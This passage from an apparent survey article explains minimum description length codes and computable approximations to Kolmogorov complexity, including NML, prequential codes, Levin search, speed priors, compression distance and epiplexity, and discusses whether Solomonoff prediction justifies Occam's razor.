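Stating k parameters for a model of n tosses takes about (k/2) log₂ n bits. A model that predicts each toss from the previous ten needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 parameters, one for each possible run of ten. At about 5 bits each, the parameters would take about five times as many bits as listing the 1,000 tosses.

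### What is arbitrary about it

The probability of the data under H determines L(D | H), but nothing so far determines the code for the hypotheses. Someone who expects a coin to land heads with probability 0.7 could reserve a one-bit codeword for that value, which would lower the total from 886 bits to 882.

This freedom to choose the code does little harm in the long run. Grünwald reports that for many models, including coins whose bias depends on any fixed number of previous tosses, two-part MDL eventually selects the true source with probability 1, provided the source has a codeword and the code does not change with the amount of data. How long this takes depends on the code, and the result does not show which code to choose when data are scarce.

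MDL can fail completely if its code for sources changes with the amount of data. For each number of tosses n, one could assign codewords only to sources that predict every toss with certainty from the tosses before it. Each such source either contradicts the data or fits them perfectly, so MDL would always select a perfect fit and overfit, however many tosses it had.

Spacing the values evenly is not neutral either, because equal steps in the probability of heads are unequal steps in the odds, and an analyst could just as well use the odds. The best spacing also depends on the coin's probability of heads. It is about 0.05 near 0.7 but only 0.01 near 0.99, where the frequency of heads fluctuates less.

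The two-part code also wastes codewords. Once the sender has stated that exactly 700 of the 1,000 tosses were heads, the code for the 0.7 coin still reserves codewords for sequences with 699 or 701 heads, which the receiver can already rule out. The sender could instead number all the sequences with exactly 700 heads and send the number of the right one, which takes 876.1 bits. Adding 10.0 bits for the count gives 886.1 bits, which is shorter than the two-part code's 891.3 bits at this precision.

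*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the two-part code generally suboptimal among universal codes. A universal code for a model encodes any data in only slightly more bits than the model's best-fitting hypothesis would. It is universal only relative to that model, whereas Solomonoff's universal prior covers everything a computer can calculate. From 1984, Rissanen developed universal codes that describe the data in one part, without first stating a hypothesis.

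### Bayesian mixtures

A Bayesian mixture gives each hypothesis in the model a weight w(H) and averages the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the data:

P(D) = Σ w(H) P(D | H).

If the hypotheses vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. The data then take −log₂ P(D) bits.

A two-part code with L(H) = −log₂ w(H) uses only the largest term of this sum. The mixture adds all the other terms, so it never needs more bits. If the 1,001 coins with probabilities 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1 have equal weights, the two-part code needs 891.3 bits for the 1,000 tosses and the mixture needs 886.1. The mixture needs fewer bits because it includes coins such as 0.69 and 0.71, which fit the tosses almost as well as 0.70 does. Spreading the weight evenly over all probabilities between 0 and 1 also gives 886.1 bits. This mixture makes every number of heads equally probable, so it assigns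 the same lengths as a code that states the number of heads and then the sequence's position in a list of all sequences with that many heads.

Solomonoff's predictor also adds up many explanations instead of using only the shortest. Unlike his sum, the sum over a family of coins is one a computer can evaluate. For some models, the sum is an integral that has a formula if the weights have a suitable form. For others, a computer has to approximate the integral, which can be slow. Someone still has to choose the weights.

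### Normalised maximum likelihood

Regret is one way to compare universal codes without assuming any weights. A code's regret on some data is the number of extra bits it needs compared with the best hypothesis in the model, chosen with hindsight. The best coin for the 1,000 tosses needs 881.3 bits and the evenly weighted mixture needs 886.1, so the mixture's regret is 4.8 bits. If every toss had landed heads, the best coin would have needed 0 bits and the mixture 10.0, so its regret would have been 10.0 bits.

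The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code minimises the worst-case regret, which is the largest regret a code can have on any data. Yuri Shtarkov published the code in 1987, and Rissanen made it central to MDL in 1996.

For two tosses, the construction starts with the highest probability that any coin gives each outcome. This is 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails, and 1/4 for each of the mixed outcomes, which the fair coin fits best. These four numbers add up to 2.5, so by the Kraft inequality no code can match them all. Dividing each by 2.5 gives the probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The matching code has a regret of log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits, on all four outcomes. Any other code must give at least one outcome a lower probability, and so has a higher regret on that outcome.

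The general formula is

P_NML(D) = max_H P(D | H) / Σ max_H P(D′ | H),

where the sum runs over all data D′ that could have occurred. The logarithm of this sum is the regret of the code and also measures the complexity of the model. A model that can fit many different datasets well has a large sum. It makes no difference whether one describes the coins by probabilities or by odds, because only the best fit to each dataset enters the formula.

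For 1,000 tosses, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms, but all sequences with the same number of heads contribute equally, so a computer only has to add 1,001 numbers. The sum is about 40.3, and its logarithm is 5.3 bits. The NML code therefore needs 886.6 bits for the tosses with 700 heads. That is half a bit more than the evenly weighted mixture needs, but the NML code's regret would still be 5.3 bits if every toss had landed heads. Grünwald interprets the sum as the number of hypotheses in the model that can be distinguished using the data, which here means about forty coins with different biases.

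For many models with k parameters and plenty of data, the complexity is approximately

(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ.

Here |I(θ)| is the determinant of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish θ from nearby values. For the coin, I(θ) is 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and the integral is π, which again gives 5.3 bits. The integral can differ between models with the same number of parameters, so NML can assign Stevens' model of sensation a higher complexity than Fechner's. Grünwald warns that in general the approximation is valid only if there are far fewer parameters than data points.

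### When normalised maximum likelihood is infinite

When a single reading comes from a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean, the best mean in hindsight is the reading itself, so every possible reading gets the same maximum density. This density adds up to infinity over the whole number line, so no code has a finite worst-case regret. Grünwald and Roos (2019) note in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that the same problem affects almost every parametric model with unbounded outcomes.

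Restricting the mean to a bounded range makes the sum finite, but it is unclear where the boundaries should be. Grünwald and Roos prefer to multiply each hypothesis's likelihood by a weight before taking the maximum. These weights, which they call a luckiness function, need not add up to 1. If the data fit a hypothesis with a large weight, the analyst is lucky and gets a short description from a small sample. Otherwise, the code needs a larger sample to do well.

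The first few observations can also supply the weights. In the normal example, the analyst can set one reading aside and weight each mean by the density it gives to that reading. The sum over the remaining readings is then finite. Grünwald and Roos cite an argument from Grünwald's 2007 textbook that choosing weights this way is the best default.

Even a finite sum can be hard to calculate. Grünwald and Roos report that Suzuki and Yamanishi found explicit formulas in 2018 for the normal distribution and several others, with suitable luckiness functions. For data in a fixed number of categories, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of data points. Many irregular models have no exact method that is fast enough, so people use approximations or return to two-part codes.

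The analyst must also know the number of data points before encoding begins, because the probability that the NML code gives to the first outcomes depends on the total number. The code for two coin tosses gives two heads a probability of 0.4, while the code for three tosses gives the sequences that begin with two heads a total probability of 31/78, or about 0.397.

Even when each model has a one-part code, we still have to choose a model, and a two-part code remains natural for that choice. Suppose 100 measurements might help to predict a patient's blood pressure. The code can first state how many of them to use, which takes log₂ 101 bits, and then which ones. Specifying three measurements takes about 24 bits in total and specifying fifty takes about 103, so choosing fifty has to improve the fit by more.

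Finding the best selection is harder than scoring it, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. People often use the lasso instead, a much faster method that penalises the absolute size of each coefficient and sets many of them to zero. Grünwald and Roos show that the lasso's penalty corresponds to a luckiness function, so one can regard the lasso as a form of MDL. This is part of a broader change in the theory. Grünwald and Roos conclude that, after thirty years, nothing indicates any need for two-part codes, which some followers of MDL used to think gave inherently better estimates.

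### Prequential codes

A prequential code encodes each item with a model fitted to the items before it. For a coin, one can estimate the probability of heads as

(heads so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1).

The first toss has a probability of ½, so it takes 1 bit to encode. If it lands heads, the estimated probability of heads rises to 0.75, and another head takes 0.42 bits. The receiver has already decoded the earlier tosses and can repeat the calculation, so the sender never has to state a parameter.

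Without the added half, the probability of heads after a single head would be 1, so a tail would have probability 0 and no codeword.

The prequential code needs 886.6 bits for the 1,000 tosses, in any order. Grünwald and Roos point out that this rule gives exactly the same lengths as a mixture that weights each coin by Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). Laplace's rule of succession likewise gives the same lengths as the evenly weighted mixture, and needs 886.1 bits. With most other models, a prequential code and a mixture can behave similarly but not identically.

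A prequential code works with any method that learns from past data and gives probabilities for the next item. It requires no integral, no sum over data that did not occur, and no advance knowledge of the number of items. As *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* notes, it also removes the need to choose a precision for the parameters, which makes it attractive for neural networks.

Prequential codes have a weaker guarantee than mixtures and NML codes. For mixtures and NML codes, the regret stays close to (k/2) log₂ n on every sufficiently regular sequence, whatever its source. For prequential codes, Grünwald and Roos report this result only on average, and only if the data come from the model. For example, if one estimates the mean of readings that have twice the variance the model assumes, the logarithmic part of the expected regret doubles from ½ log₂ n to log₂ n. No estimator that always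 predicts with a member of the model can avoid this problem in general. Slightly widening each prediction solves it, but the predictions then no longer belong to the model.

Encoding one item at a time also shows why a richer model can be worse at first, even if it is better in the end. Early on, the coin model with memory has two probabilities to estimate from very few tosses, so the model without memory often predicts better. The switch distribution, a more recent universal code, accounts for this by encoding the first tosses with the simpler model and the later ones with the richer model, averaging over all the points where the switch could occur.

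Grünwald and Roos present the switch distribution as nearly resolving an old conflict between AIC and BIC. If one of the models being compared contains the true source, BIC eventually selects the smallest such model, and so do the two-part, mixture, NML and prequential codes. AIC may keep selecting a larger model than necessary, but its predictions can approach the best possible ones faster, by a factor of order log n. No method can have both advantages in full. The switch distribution eventually selects the right model, and its predictions converge more slowly than the best possible rate by only a factor of order log log n.

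### Minimum message length and the Bayesian information criterion

Wallace's minimum message length (MML) method also uses two-part codes and often gives similar results to MDL, but it starts from the analyst's beliefs, expressed as an explicit prior. If the analyst believes that only one coin in a thousand has a probability of heads between 0.675 and 0.725, stating a value in this range takes about 10 bits, compared with 4.3 in the evenly spaced code. MML chooses the precision of each parameter to make the whole message as short as possible given those beliefs. The message always includes a specific hypothesis with all its parameters, whereas an NML code or a mixture can be used to compare two models without stating a specific hypothesis from either.

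Rissanen did not want to rely on such beliefs. As Grünwald explains, he regarded models as languages for describing data, none of which had to be true. Worst-case regret suits this view because its definition doesn't require a true source.

The contrast is less sharp once MDL uses luckiness functions, which the analyst must choose and which, as Grünwald and Roos acknowledge, are often partly subjective. They maintain that the weights still have a different meaning. A Bayesian who gives a small model a high prior considers it likely to be true, or at least expects the best predictions from acting as if it were. Someone using MDL may give it a large weight only in the hope that it will predict reasonably well from a small sample, while expecting a larger model to predict better with more data. The two can still do the same calculation when the luckiness weights form a probability distribution.

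BIC is a simpler criterion that adds a penalty of ½ log₂ n bits for each parameter. For the coin this gives 881.3 + 5.0 = 886.3 bits, close to the 886.6 of the NML code. BIC includes the part of the complexity that grows with sample size and omits the rest, including the integral that distinguishes Stevens' model from Fechner's.

The terms BIC drops matter less as data accumulate, but they can decide which model is chosen in a small sample. BIC also ignores that some parameters depend on only part of the data. In the coin with memory, one probability is estimated from the 700 tosses that follow a head and the other from the 300 that follow a tail, but BIC treats each as if it were estimated from all 1,000. It therefore adds 5.0 bits for the memory, whereas mixtures with Jeffreys' prior add about 4.2. If the memory saved 4.5 bits, the mixtures would select it but BIC would not.

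### Regularities outside the family

These codes can use only the regularities that the chosen family can express. For example, a sequence of a million symbols might have a tail at every prime-numbered position and a head everywhere else, much like the sequence that Putnam used against Carnap. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, so the best biased coin needs about 397,000 bits. The coin with memory needs slightly fewer, about 387,000, because no two tails are adjacent after the third position. Yet a program of fewer than a hundred characters, or less than 800 bits at eight bits per character, can print the whole sequence by testing each number for divisors.

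Using a mixture, an NML code or a prequential code changes these totals by only a few bits, because each is designed to compress nearly as well as the best coin in the same family. The difference in length between these coin-based codes and the program grows as the sequence gets longer.

Grünwald accepts that practical MDL, like any computable method, will always fail to compress some regular sequences, but knowledge of the subject often helps in choosing a suitable family of hypotheses. He also notes that, on Rissanen's view, calling data noisy means only that the current model cannot compress them, since a different model might compress them very well. Someone who suspects that a sequence depends on the primes can add that hypothesis to the family in advance and assign it a codeword. MDL will then select the hypothesis as soon as it saves more bits than its codeword takes. If nobody thinks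 of the hypothesis, MDL will treat the positions of the primes as random.

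## Which other computable measures approximate program length, and what do they miss?

An MDL code can use only the regularities built into its family of hypotheses. Other computable measures are meant to approximate program length more closely. Some allow any program but limit or penalise its running time. Others run fast on long data but detect only certain regularities, such as repetition.

The output of a pseudorandom generator shows the difference. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Cryptography depends on these generators, although nobody has proved that they exist. Suppose a generator takes 10,000 bits to write down and turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits in 2³⁰ steps, about a billion. The generator and seed together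 then give a 10,256-bit program for the output, about 1% of the output's length.

No fast compressor can find this regularity. A code fixed in advance almost never shortens real coin flips by more than 20 bits. If a fast compressor regularly shortened the generator's output by more than that, it would be a fast test that distinguishes the output from coin flips, and the generator's definition rules out such a test.

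### Programs with a time limit

The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is a limit chosen beforehand, such as n². K is uncomputable because some programs may never stop, but a time limit ensures that every run ends. A computer can therefore find Kᵗ(x) by trying programs in order of length until one prints x within the limit.

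For the generator's million digits, a limit of n² allows 10¹² steps, so Kᵗ is at most 10,256 bits. A limit of 100n allows only 10⁸ steps, which is too few for the generator to finish, so Kᵗ could be close to a million bits.

This search is computable but infeasible, because there are about 2^10,256 shorter programs to try first. Even someone who knew the generator and lacked only the seed would have to try up to 2^256 seeds, or about 10^77.

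Whether a cleverer method exists depends on whether one-way functions exist, a central open question in cryptography. A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard on average. "Mildly hard on average" means that, for some fixed polynomial p, every fast algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the strings of length n, once n is large enough. The result holds for every polynomial time limit that is at least slightly larger than n.

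One direction of the proof uses pseudorandom generators, which can be built from any one-way function. A string of coin flips almost always has a high Kᵗ, while a generator's output has a low one. A fast algorithm that computed Kᵗ for every string could therefore tell them apart, so generators could not exist. Earlier researchers had already shown this. An algorithm that is wrong on a few strings is harder to rule out, because generator outputs are so rare that it could be wrong on exactly those. Liu and Pass therefore use generators that lengthen the seed by only about log n digits and preserve nearly all of its randomness. The outputs of these generators are common enough that the algorithm must be right on many of them.

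The other direction uses a function that takes a number ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, runs the program for t(n) steps, and returns ℓ and the program's output. This function is easy to calculate, but anyone who could invert it could look for a 1-bit program that prints x, then a 2-bit program, and so on. The length of the first one found would be Kᵗ(x). So if Kᵗ is hard to calculate, the function is hard to invert at least some of the time, and a standard construction turns it into a fully one-way function.

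Kᵗ is easy to estimate for most strings. Because nearly all strings have no pattern, an algorithm that always answers n, the string's length, is within about 20 bits for all but one in a million million-bit strings. Liu and Pass show that if one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can be this close much more often. A learner cares about the rare strings that do have a pattern, but the theorem concerns strings drawn uniformly at random, so it doesn't show that Kᵗ is hard to estimate for weather records or English text.

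### Levin's measure and universal search

Leonid Levin's measure needs no time limit. It charges each program for its running time:

Kt(x) = min over p of (|p| + log₂ time(p)),

where p ranges over the programs that print x. Doubling the running time therefore costs one bit. A 100-bit program that takes 2⁶⁰ steps costs 160 bits, so a 130-bit program that takes 2²⁰ steps, at 150 bits, is preferable. For the generator's output, Levin's measure is at most 10,256 + 30 = 10,286 bits.

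The measure is computable because a program that quotes x in full has a total of only slightly more than n bits, even after its running time is counted. Any program that runs for more steps than 2 to the power of that total already has a higher total, so the computer can stop running it.

Levin also devised a search for the program that outputs x with the smallest sum of length and log₂ running time. In phase i, the search runs each program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps. In phase 20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program gets 32. A program finishes in the first phase whose number is at least its sum, so the search finds x in phase Kt(x), rounded up. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) calculate in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that the first k phases take 2^(k+1)(k − 1) + 2 steps. For k = 20 this is about 40 million. Each further phase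 slightly more than doubles the total, and the generator's output could need 10,286 phases.

The same search can solve any problem whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Apart from the time for checking, it is as fast as the best program for the problem, up to a constant factor. That factor grows as 2^|p|, where |p| is the length of the best program in bits, so for a 100-bit program it is about 10³⁰. *Algorithmic information theory* (Hutter, 2007) concludes that the method is not applicable in this form. Jürgen Schmidhuber later built practical variants by choosing the programming language carefully and reusing parts of earlier solutions.

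### The speed prior

Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. Solomonoff's universal prior gives a program p the weight 2^(−|p|), however slow it is. The speed prior sums the outputs of Levin's search, giving less weight to those from later phases. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, each program then has the weight 2^(−2|p|)/time. They propose a variant with the weight 2^(−|p|)/time, which counts the length only once.

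The variant and Schmidhuber's prior can rank programs differently. For example, the variant gives a 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps 0.8 times the weight of a 13-bit program that takes 100 steps. Schmidhuber's prior gives the shorter program 6.4 times the weight of the longer one.

Under both priors, the total probability of strings that no program can print within t steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. Using either prior therefore amounts to assuming that a fast process produced the data. This is a stronger assumption than Solomonoff's, which is only that some program can compute the source.

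If the assumption holds, the variant learns well. It makes at most |p| + log₂ time(p) errors on a sequence that p generates, by the same halving argument that limits Solomonoff's errors. For the generator's million digits, the limit is 10,286 errors. Unlike Solomonoff's bound, this one rises as the sequence grows, because it includes the logarithm of the running time.

For random data from a source whose probabilities a fast program can estimate, the variant's expected extra loss over n predictions is at most of order √(n log n). The same proof gives no useful bound for Schmidhuber's prior, because a program for random data has to contain the codeword for the outcomes, and his prior counts that codeword's length twice. Filan and colleagues left open in 2016 how well his prior predicts such data.

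Both priors are computable, but neither is feasible to compute. Closely approximating Schmidhuber's takes exponential time in the length of the string, and the method Filan and colleagues give for their variant takes doubly exponential time. They also prove that no polynomial-time method exists for either prior. If one did, Putnam's construction could use it to produce a quickly computable sequence on which every prediction is wrong. This would be a contradiction, because both priors make few errors on any quickly computable sequence.

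Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time on a sequence generated by a fast program p, but the polynomial contains a factor of about 2^(2|p|), which is 2^20,512 for the generator.

### Lempel-Ziv compression

The compressors on ordinary computers avoid the search through programs by looking for something much narrower. Many derive from methods that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977 and 1978. The 1978 method cuts a string into phrases, each of which is the longest phrase already on its list plus one new digit. It cuts sixteen alternating digits as follows:

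0 | 1 | 01 | 010 | 10 | 101 | 0101

The sender encodes each phrase as the number of the earlier phrase followed by the new digit. There are few earlier phrases at first, so their numbers are short. The seven phrases take 14 bits for the numbers and 7 for the new digits, so the 16-digit string takes 21 bits in total.

The method saves space only as the phrases get longer. It encodes "01" repeated thirty-two times in 15 phrases and 60 bits, slightly fewer than the original 64 digits. The irregular 64-digit string from the comparison of entropy and complexity takes 21 phrases and more than 90 bits. A million alternating digits take about 2,000 phrases and 22,000 bits, a reduction of 98%, but a Python program of 18 characters, or 144 bits, prints the same digits.

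With unlimited memory, these methods approach the entropy rate (the entropy per digit over long blocks) of any source with stable statistics. In *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016), Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues object that the methods are therefore no closer to algorithmic complexity than entropy is. Their example is the sequence of whole numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A very small program can generate it, but its digits appear random when only their frequencies are measured. A Lempel-Ziv compressor finds no useful repetition in the generator's output and writes more than a million bits.

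Vitányi defends using ordinary compressors on natural data. He assumes that such data contain mostly regularities that a good compressor finds, and few hidden mathematical constructions such as the digits of π. If so, the compressed length is not much greater than K. He also cites Peter Bloem and colleagues, who made this idea exact. They showed that if the data come from a specified class of models, a computable function can approximate K so that the probability of an error above k bits falls exponentially with k. As in MDL, someone has to choose the model class.

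### Compression as a measure of similarity

Even a crude compressor can be useful for comparing files. Let C(x) be the compressed length of x, and C(xy) that of x followed by y. The normalised compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

If two files compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bits separately and to 1,500 together, their distance is 500/1,200, or about 0.42. Files with nothing in common have a distance near 1, and identical files should have a distance near 0. But if a file is longer than the window in which a compressor searches for repetition, the compressor may not detect that a second copy repeats the first, and the distance between the two copies can be well above 0.

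In *Clustering by Compression*, Cilibrasi and Vitanyi used the distance to arrange the mitochondrial genomes of 24 species in a family tree, and the result agreed with accepted biology. When they grouped 36 pieces of music into pop, jazz and classical, six were misplaced. The method used no knowledge of genetics or music. They warn that the method responds to the dominant similarity between two files, which may not be the one the user has in mind.

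The distance uses C to approximate an ideal defined with K. Vitanyi (2012), in *Information Distance*, reports that this ideal is even less computable than K, because no procedure can approach it steadily from above or below.

Encryption can make the compression distance much larger than the ideal distance. Suppose a million-digit text has a complexity of 300,000 bits, and someone encrypts it with a 256-bit key and a 10,000-bit program. Anyone with the program and the key can turn either file into the other, so the ideal distance between them is at most about 0.03. But the compressor can't shorten the encrypted file, which takes about a million bits whether or not the original text precedes it. The compression distance is therefore about 1, the value for unrelated files.

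### Counting what small machines print

Zenil and colleagues designed the coding theorem method to find short programs, at least for short strings. It uses Levin's result that K(x) differs by at most a constant from −log₂ of the probability that a random program prints x. They estimate this probability by running a huge number of small Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. If one in 1,024 of the machines that stop prints x, the estimate of K(x) is 10 bits.

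A machine with two symbols and four states that is still running after 107 steps will never stop. Zenil and colleagues could therefore run all 3.7 billion machines on their reduced list in four hours without missing any output. For five states, they ran 9.7 trillion machines for up to 500 steps each, which took 450 days. Each calculation needs doing only once because the results go into a table.

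The table covers only short strings. For longer ones, the block decomposition method cuts the string into blocks. For each distinct block, it adds the table's value and log₂ of the number of times the block occurs. Zenil and colleagues apply it to eighteen alternating digits with overlapping blocks of twelve. The block 010101010101 occurs four times and 101010101010 three times, and the table gives each 26.99 bits. The total is 26.99 + 26.99 + 2 + 1.58, or about 57.6 bits.

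That is more than three times the length of the string. The second block is the first with its digits swapped, so the sum counts almost the same pattern twice. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) applies the method to neural network weights and acknowledges that adding up blocks ignores some of the structure they share.

Vitányi's more basic objection is that Levin's theorem holds only up to a constant, which he puts at much more than 100 bits, while the experiments concern complexities below about 20 bits. Comparing two strings doesn't remove the problem, because the constant only limits the error, which can differ from string to string. He concludes that the method is suggestive but that nobody can prove it correct in its present form.

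Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that such constants can be large, but they report that the method's values agree almost perfectly with the number of instructions in the smallest machine that prints each string, and that different kinds of machine give similar rankings. This is evidence that the values reflect something stable about small machines, but it doesn't show that they are close to K on a reference machine that can run every program.

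On long strings, the block method can also give a value that is far too low. A million binary digits contain about 83,000 separate blocks of twelve digits, but only 4,096 different blocks are possible, so each occurs about twenty times. Even if the table gave every block 40 bits, the total would be about 182,000 bits. A million coin flips would get nearly the same total, so the low value doesn't show that the method has partly discovered the generator. The formula leaves out the order of the blocks, which holds most of the information. The upper bound on K that Zenil and colleagues prove has an extra term for the number of possible arrangements.

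### Learned predictors as compressors

A neural network that predicts the next symbol can also compress data, because a symbol to which it assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. Such a network can learn grammar, facts and long-range patterns that a Lempel-Ziv method would miss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Delétang and colleagues (2023) as part of the evidence that neural networks compress many kinds of data well.

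The measured compression depends on whether the total includes the size of the network. Suppose a network has a billion weights of 16 bits each, which take up 2 gigabytes, and encodes a 1-gigabyte text in 0.1 gigabytes. The encoded text is 10% of the original size, but adding the network brings the total to 210%. If the network did equally well on 100 gigabytes of similar text, the total would be 12 gigabytes, or 12%.

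Both ways of counting can be right. If the sender and receiver already have the network, and its training data did not include the text, the network is a code fixed in advance and 10% is a legitimate description length. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, however, they have chosen a reference machine with 16 billion bits of built-in knowledge, which can hide any complexity smaller than the network. If the training data did include the text, the code was not fixed in advance, and the 10% may partly reflect memorised passages.

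The figure of 210% may also be too high. Finzi and colleagues point out that the size of directly stored weights can greatly overstate how much information they contain, especially when a large network has learned from little data. A prequential code lets the sender omit the weights, but the receiver has to repeat the whole training run.

None of this helps compress the pseudorandom generator's output. A network that predicted the next digit noticeably better than chance would be a fast way to distinguish the output from random digits, which the generator is designed to prevent. Encoding the output with a network therefore takes about one bit per digit, plus the bits needed to describe the network.

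### Epiplexity

The generator's output has a short program, but an observer without the seed can learn almost nothing from it. Finzi and colleagues define a measure that reflects this. They take a random source X, a time limit T, and all programs P that can both draw samples from a distribution and calculate the probability of a given string within that limit. Of these, they select the program that minimises

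|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity", is defined using a two-part code in which every sufficiently fast program is a possible hypothesis. The epiplexity of the source is the length of the selected program, and the time-bounded entropy is the expected code length of the data under that program. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited time can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

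For n coin flips, the best program gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy is about n bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost the same values for observers limited to polynomial time. The million digits therefore have nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, whereas Levin's measure gives at most 10,286 bits.

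The two results differ because they treat the seed differently. Levin's measure applies to a single string, and the program can contain that string's seed. Finzi and colleagues average over all seeds, so one program has to work for all of them. To calculate the probability of a given string, that program would have to check whether any seed produces it, which takes too long. If the source always produced the same string, the program could contain the seed. The epiplexity could then be about 10,000 bits, because the definition doesn't limit the time it takes to find the best program.

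An experiment with cellular automata shows how time-bounded entropy and epiplexity can differ. A cellular automaton here is a row of cells, each on or off, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained networks to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted perfectly, so both quantities were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was high and there was hardly any epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. A very short program can calculate the final row from the first in all three cases, so Kolmogorov complexity would barely distinguish them.

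Order can also matter when computing time is limited. The total K of two objects is nearly the same whichever is described first. If one-way functions exist, this fails for time-bounded complexity, an earlier result cited in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024). Finzi and colleagues found a similar effect in chess records. Networks that had to predict the moves from the final position had higher estimated entropy and epiplexity than networks given the moves first.

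The estimates are rough because no one can search all fast programs. Finzi and colleagues instead use neural networks and take the area between the training curve and its final level as the length of the program. A more rigorous method usually gives values several times smaller, although the two methods rank datasets similarly. They also prove, assuming one-way functions exist, that some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n, but this lower bound grows far more slowly than their estimates for some natural data.

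Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. A high epiplexity is also no reason to prefer a hypothesis. The relevant quantity for Occam's razor is the sum of the two parts. That sum is the length of an MDL code with a much larger family of hypotheses, which nobody can search exactly.

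### What each measure gives up

The last column refers to the generator's million digits, which have a program of 10,256 bits.

| Measure | Regularities it can use | Closeness to program length | Running time | Value for the generator's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-bounded complexity | Any that a program can use within the limit | Equals K if a shortest program is fast enough | Exponential by direct search; no fast method if one-way functions exist | At most 10,256 bits with a limit of n² |
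| Levin's measure | Any, at one bit per doubling of time | Exceeds K by at most the logarithm of a shortest program's running time | Exponential in the value itself | At most 10,286 bits |
| Speed priors | Any, with less weight for slow programs | Error bound grows with the logarithm of running time | Exponential or doubly exponential | At most 10,286 errors for the 2016 variant |
| MDL codes | Those in the chosen family | Close to the best hypothesis in the family, but possibly far above K | Often short; depends on the family | About a million bits for a family of coins |
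| Lempel-Ziv compression | Repetition | Approaches the entropy rate, but possibly far above K | Short, even for long files | More than a million bits |
| Block decomposition | Small programs within blocks, and repeated blocks | Unknown error on short strings; can be far too low on long ones | Up to years for the table, then a quick lookup | Under 200,000 bits, but the same for coin flips |
| Neural network as compressor | Those it learns in training | Depends on how one counts the network | A training run, then one prediction per symbol | About a million bits, plus the network |
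| Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy | Any that a fast probability model can use | The sum is never below the source's entropy; estimates are rough | Many training runs for an estimate | Almost no epiplexity, nearly a million bits of entropy |

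## Why should a shorter description predict better?

A short description of past data doesn't obviously help a learner predict new data. Some people defend the connection by appealing to Solomonoff's predictor, which favours compressible data and learns every computable source. This fails as a defence of simplicity, at least in its usual form. Others argue that because few descriptions are short, a short one that fits many examples probably doesn't fit them by luck. This argument works, but its conclusion is weaker than "simple hypotheses are more likely to be true".

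### The argument from Solomonoff's predictor

The argument has two premises:

1. Solomonoff's predictor favours compressible data. Of two possible continuations of a sequence, it tends to give the higher probability to the one that makes the whole sequence more compressible.
2. Solomonoff's predictor succeeds on every computable source, by the convergence theorem.

The conclusion is that favouring compressible data is a good way to predict. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, for example, presents Occam's razor as the key to solving induction problems and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter make the fullest case of this kind in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. They regard Solomonoff's method as a gold standard for induction because it assumes only that the source is computable.

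Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, replied that the argument does not justify the razor, because even if both premises are true, the predictor might succeed for some reason other than its preference for short programs. In his 2026 chapter, he attributes its success to giving every computable hypothesis some weight. The proof of the convergence theorem requires the true source to have a weight above zero, but it doesn't require simpler sources to have more weight.

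We can check this by changing the weights. A new predictor could give "1s for ever" a weight of only 2^(−1000) and "a thousand 1s, then 0s for ever" a weight of 2^(−10). If the data are 1s for ever, it may well predict a 0 at digit 1,001. But its total squared error over the infinite sequence is still at most 1,000 ln 2, or about 693, so its predictions converge on the truth, as the original predictor's do.

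Sterkenburg also shows that the preference for short programs depends on how one defines the universal priors. There are infinitely many of these priors, one for each suitable machine. The usual definition feeds the machine fair coin flips, but feeding biased coin flips to other machines produces exactly the same family of priors. If the coin shows 1 with probability 0.9, a program of twenty 1s has a weight of about 0.12, while a program of ten 0s has a weight of one in ten billion. The longer program has far more weight, even though the priors are the same and predict equally well.

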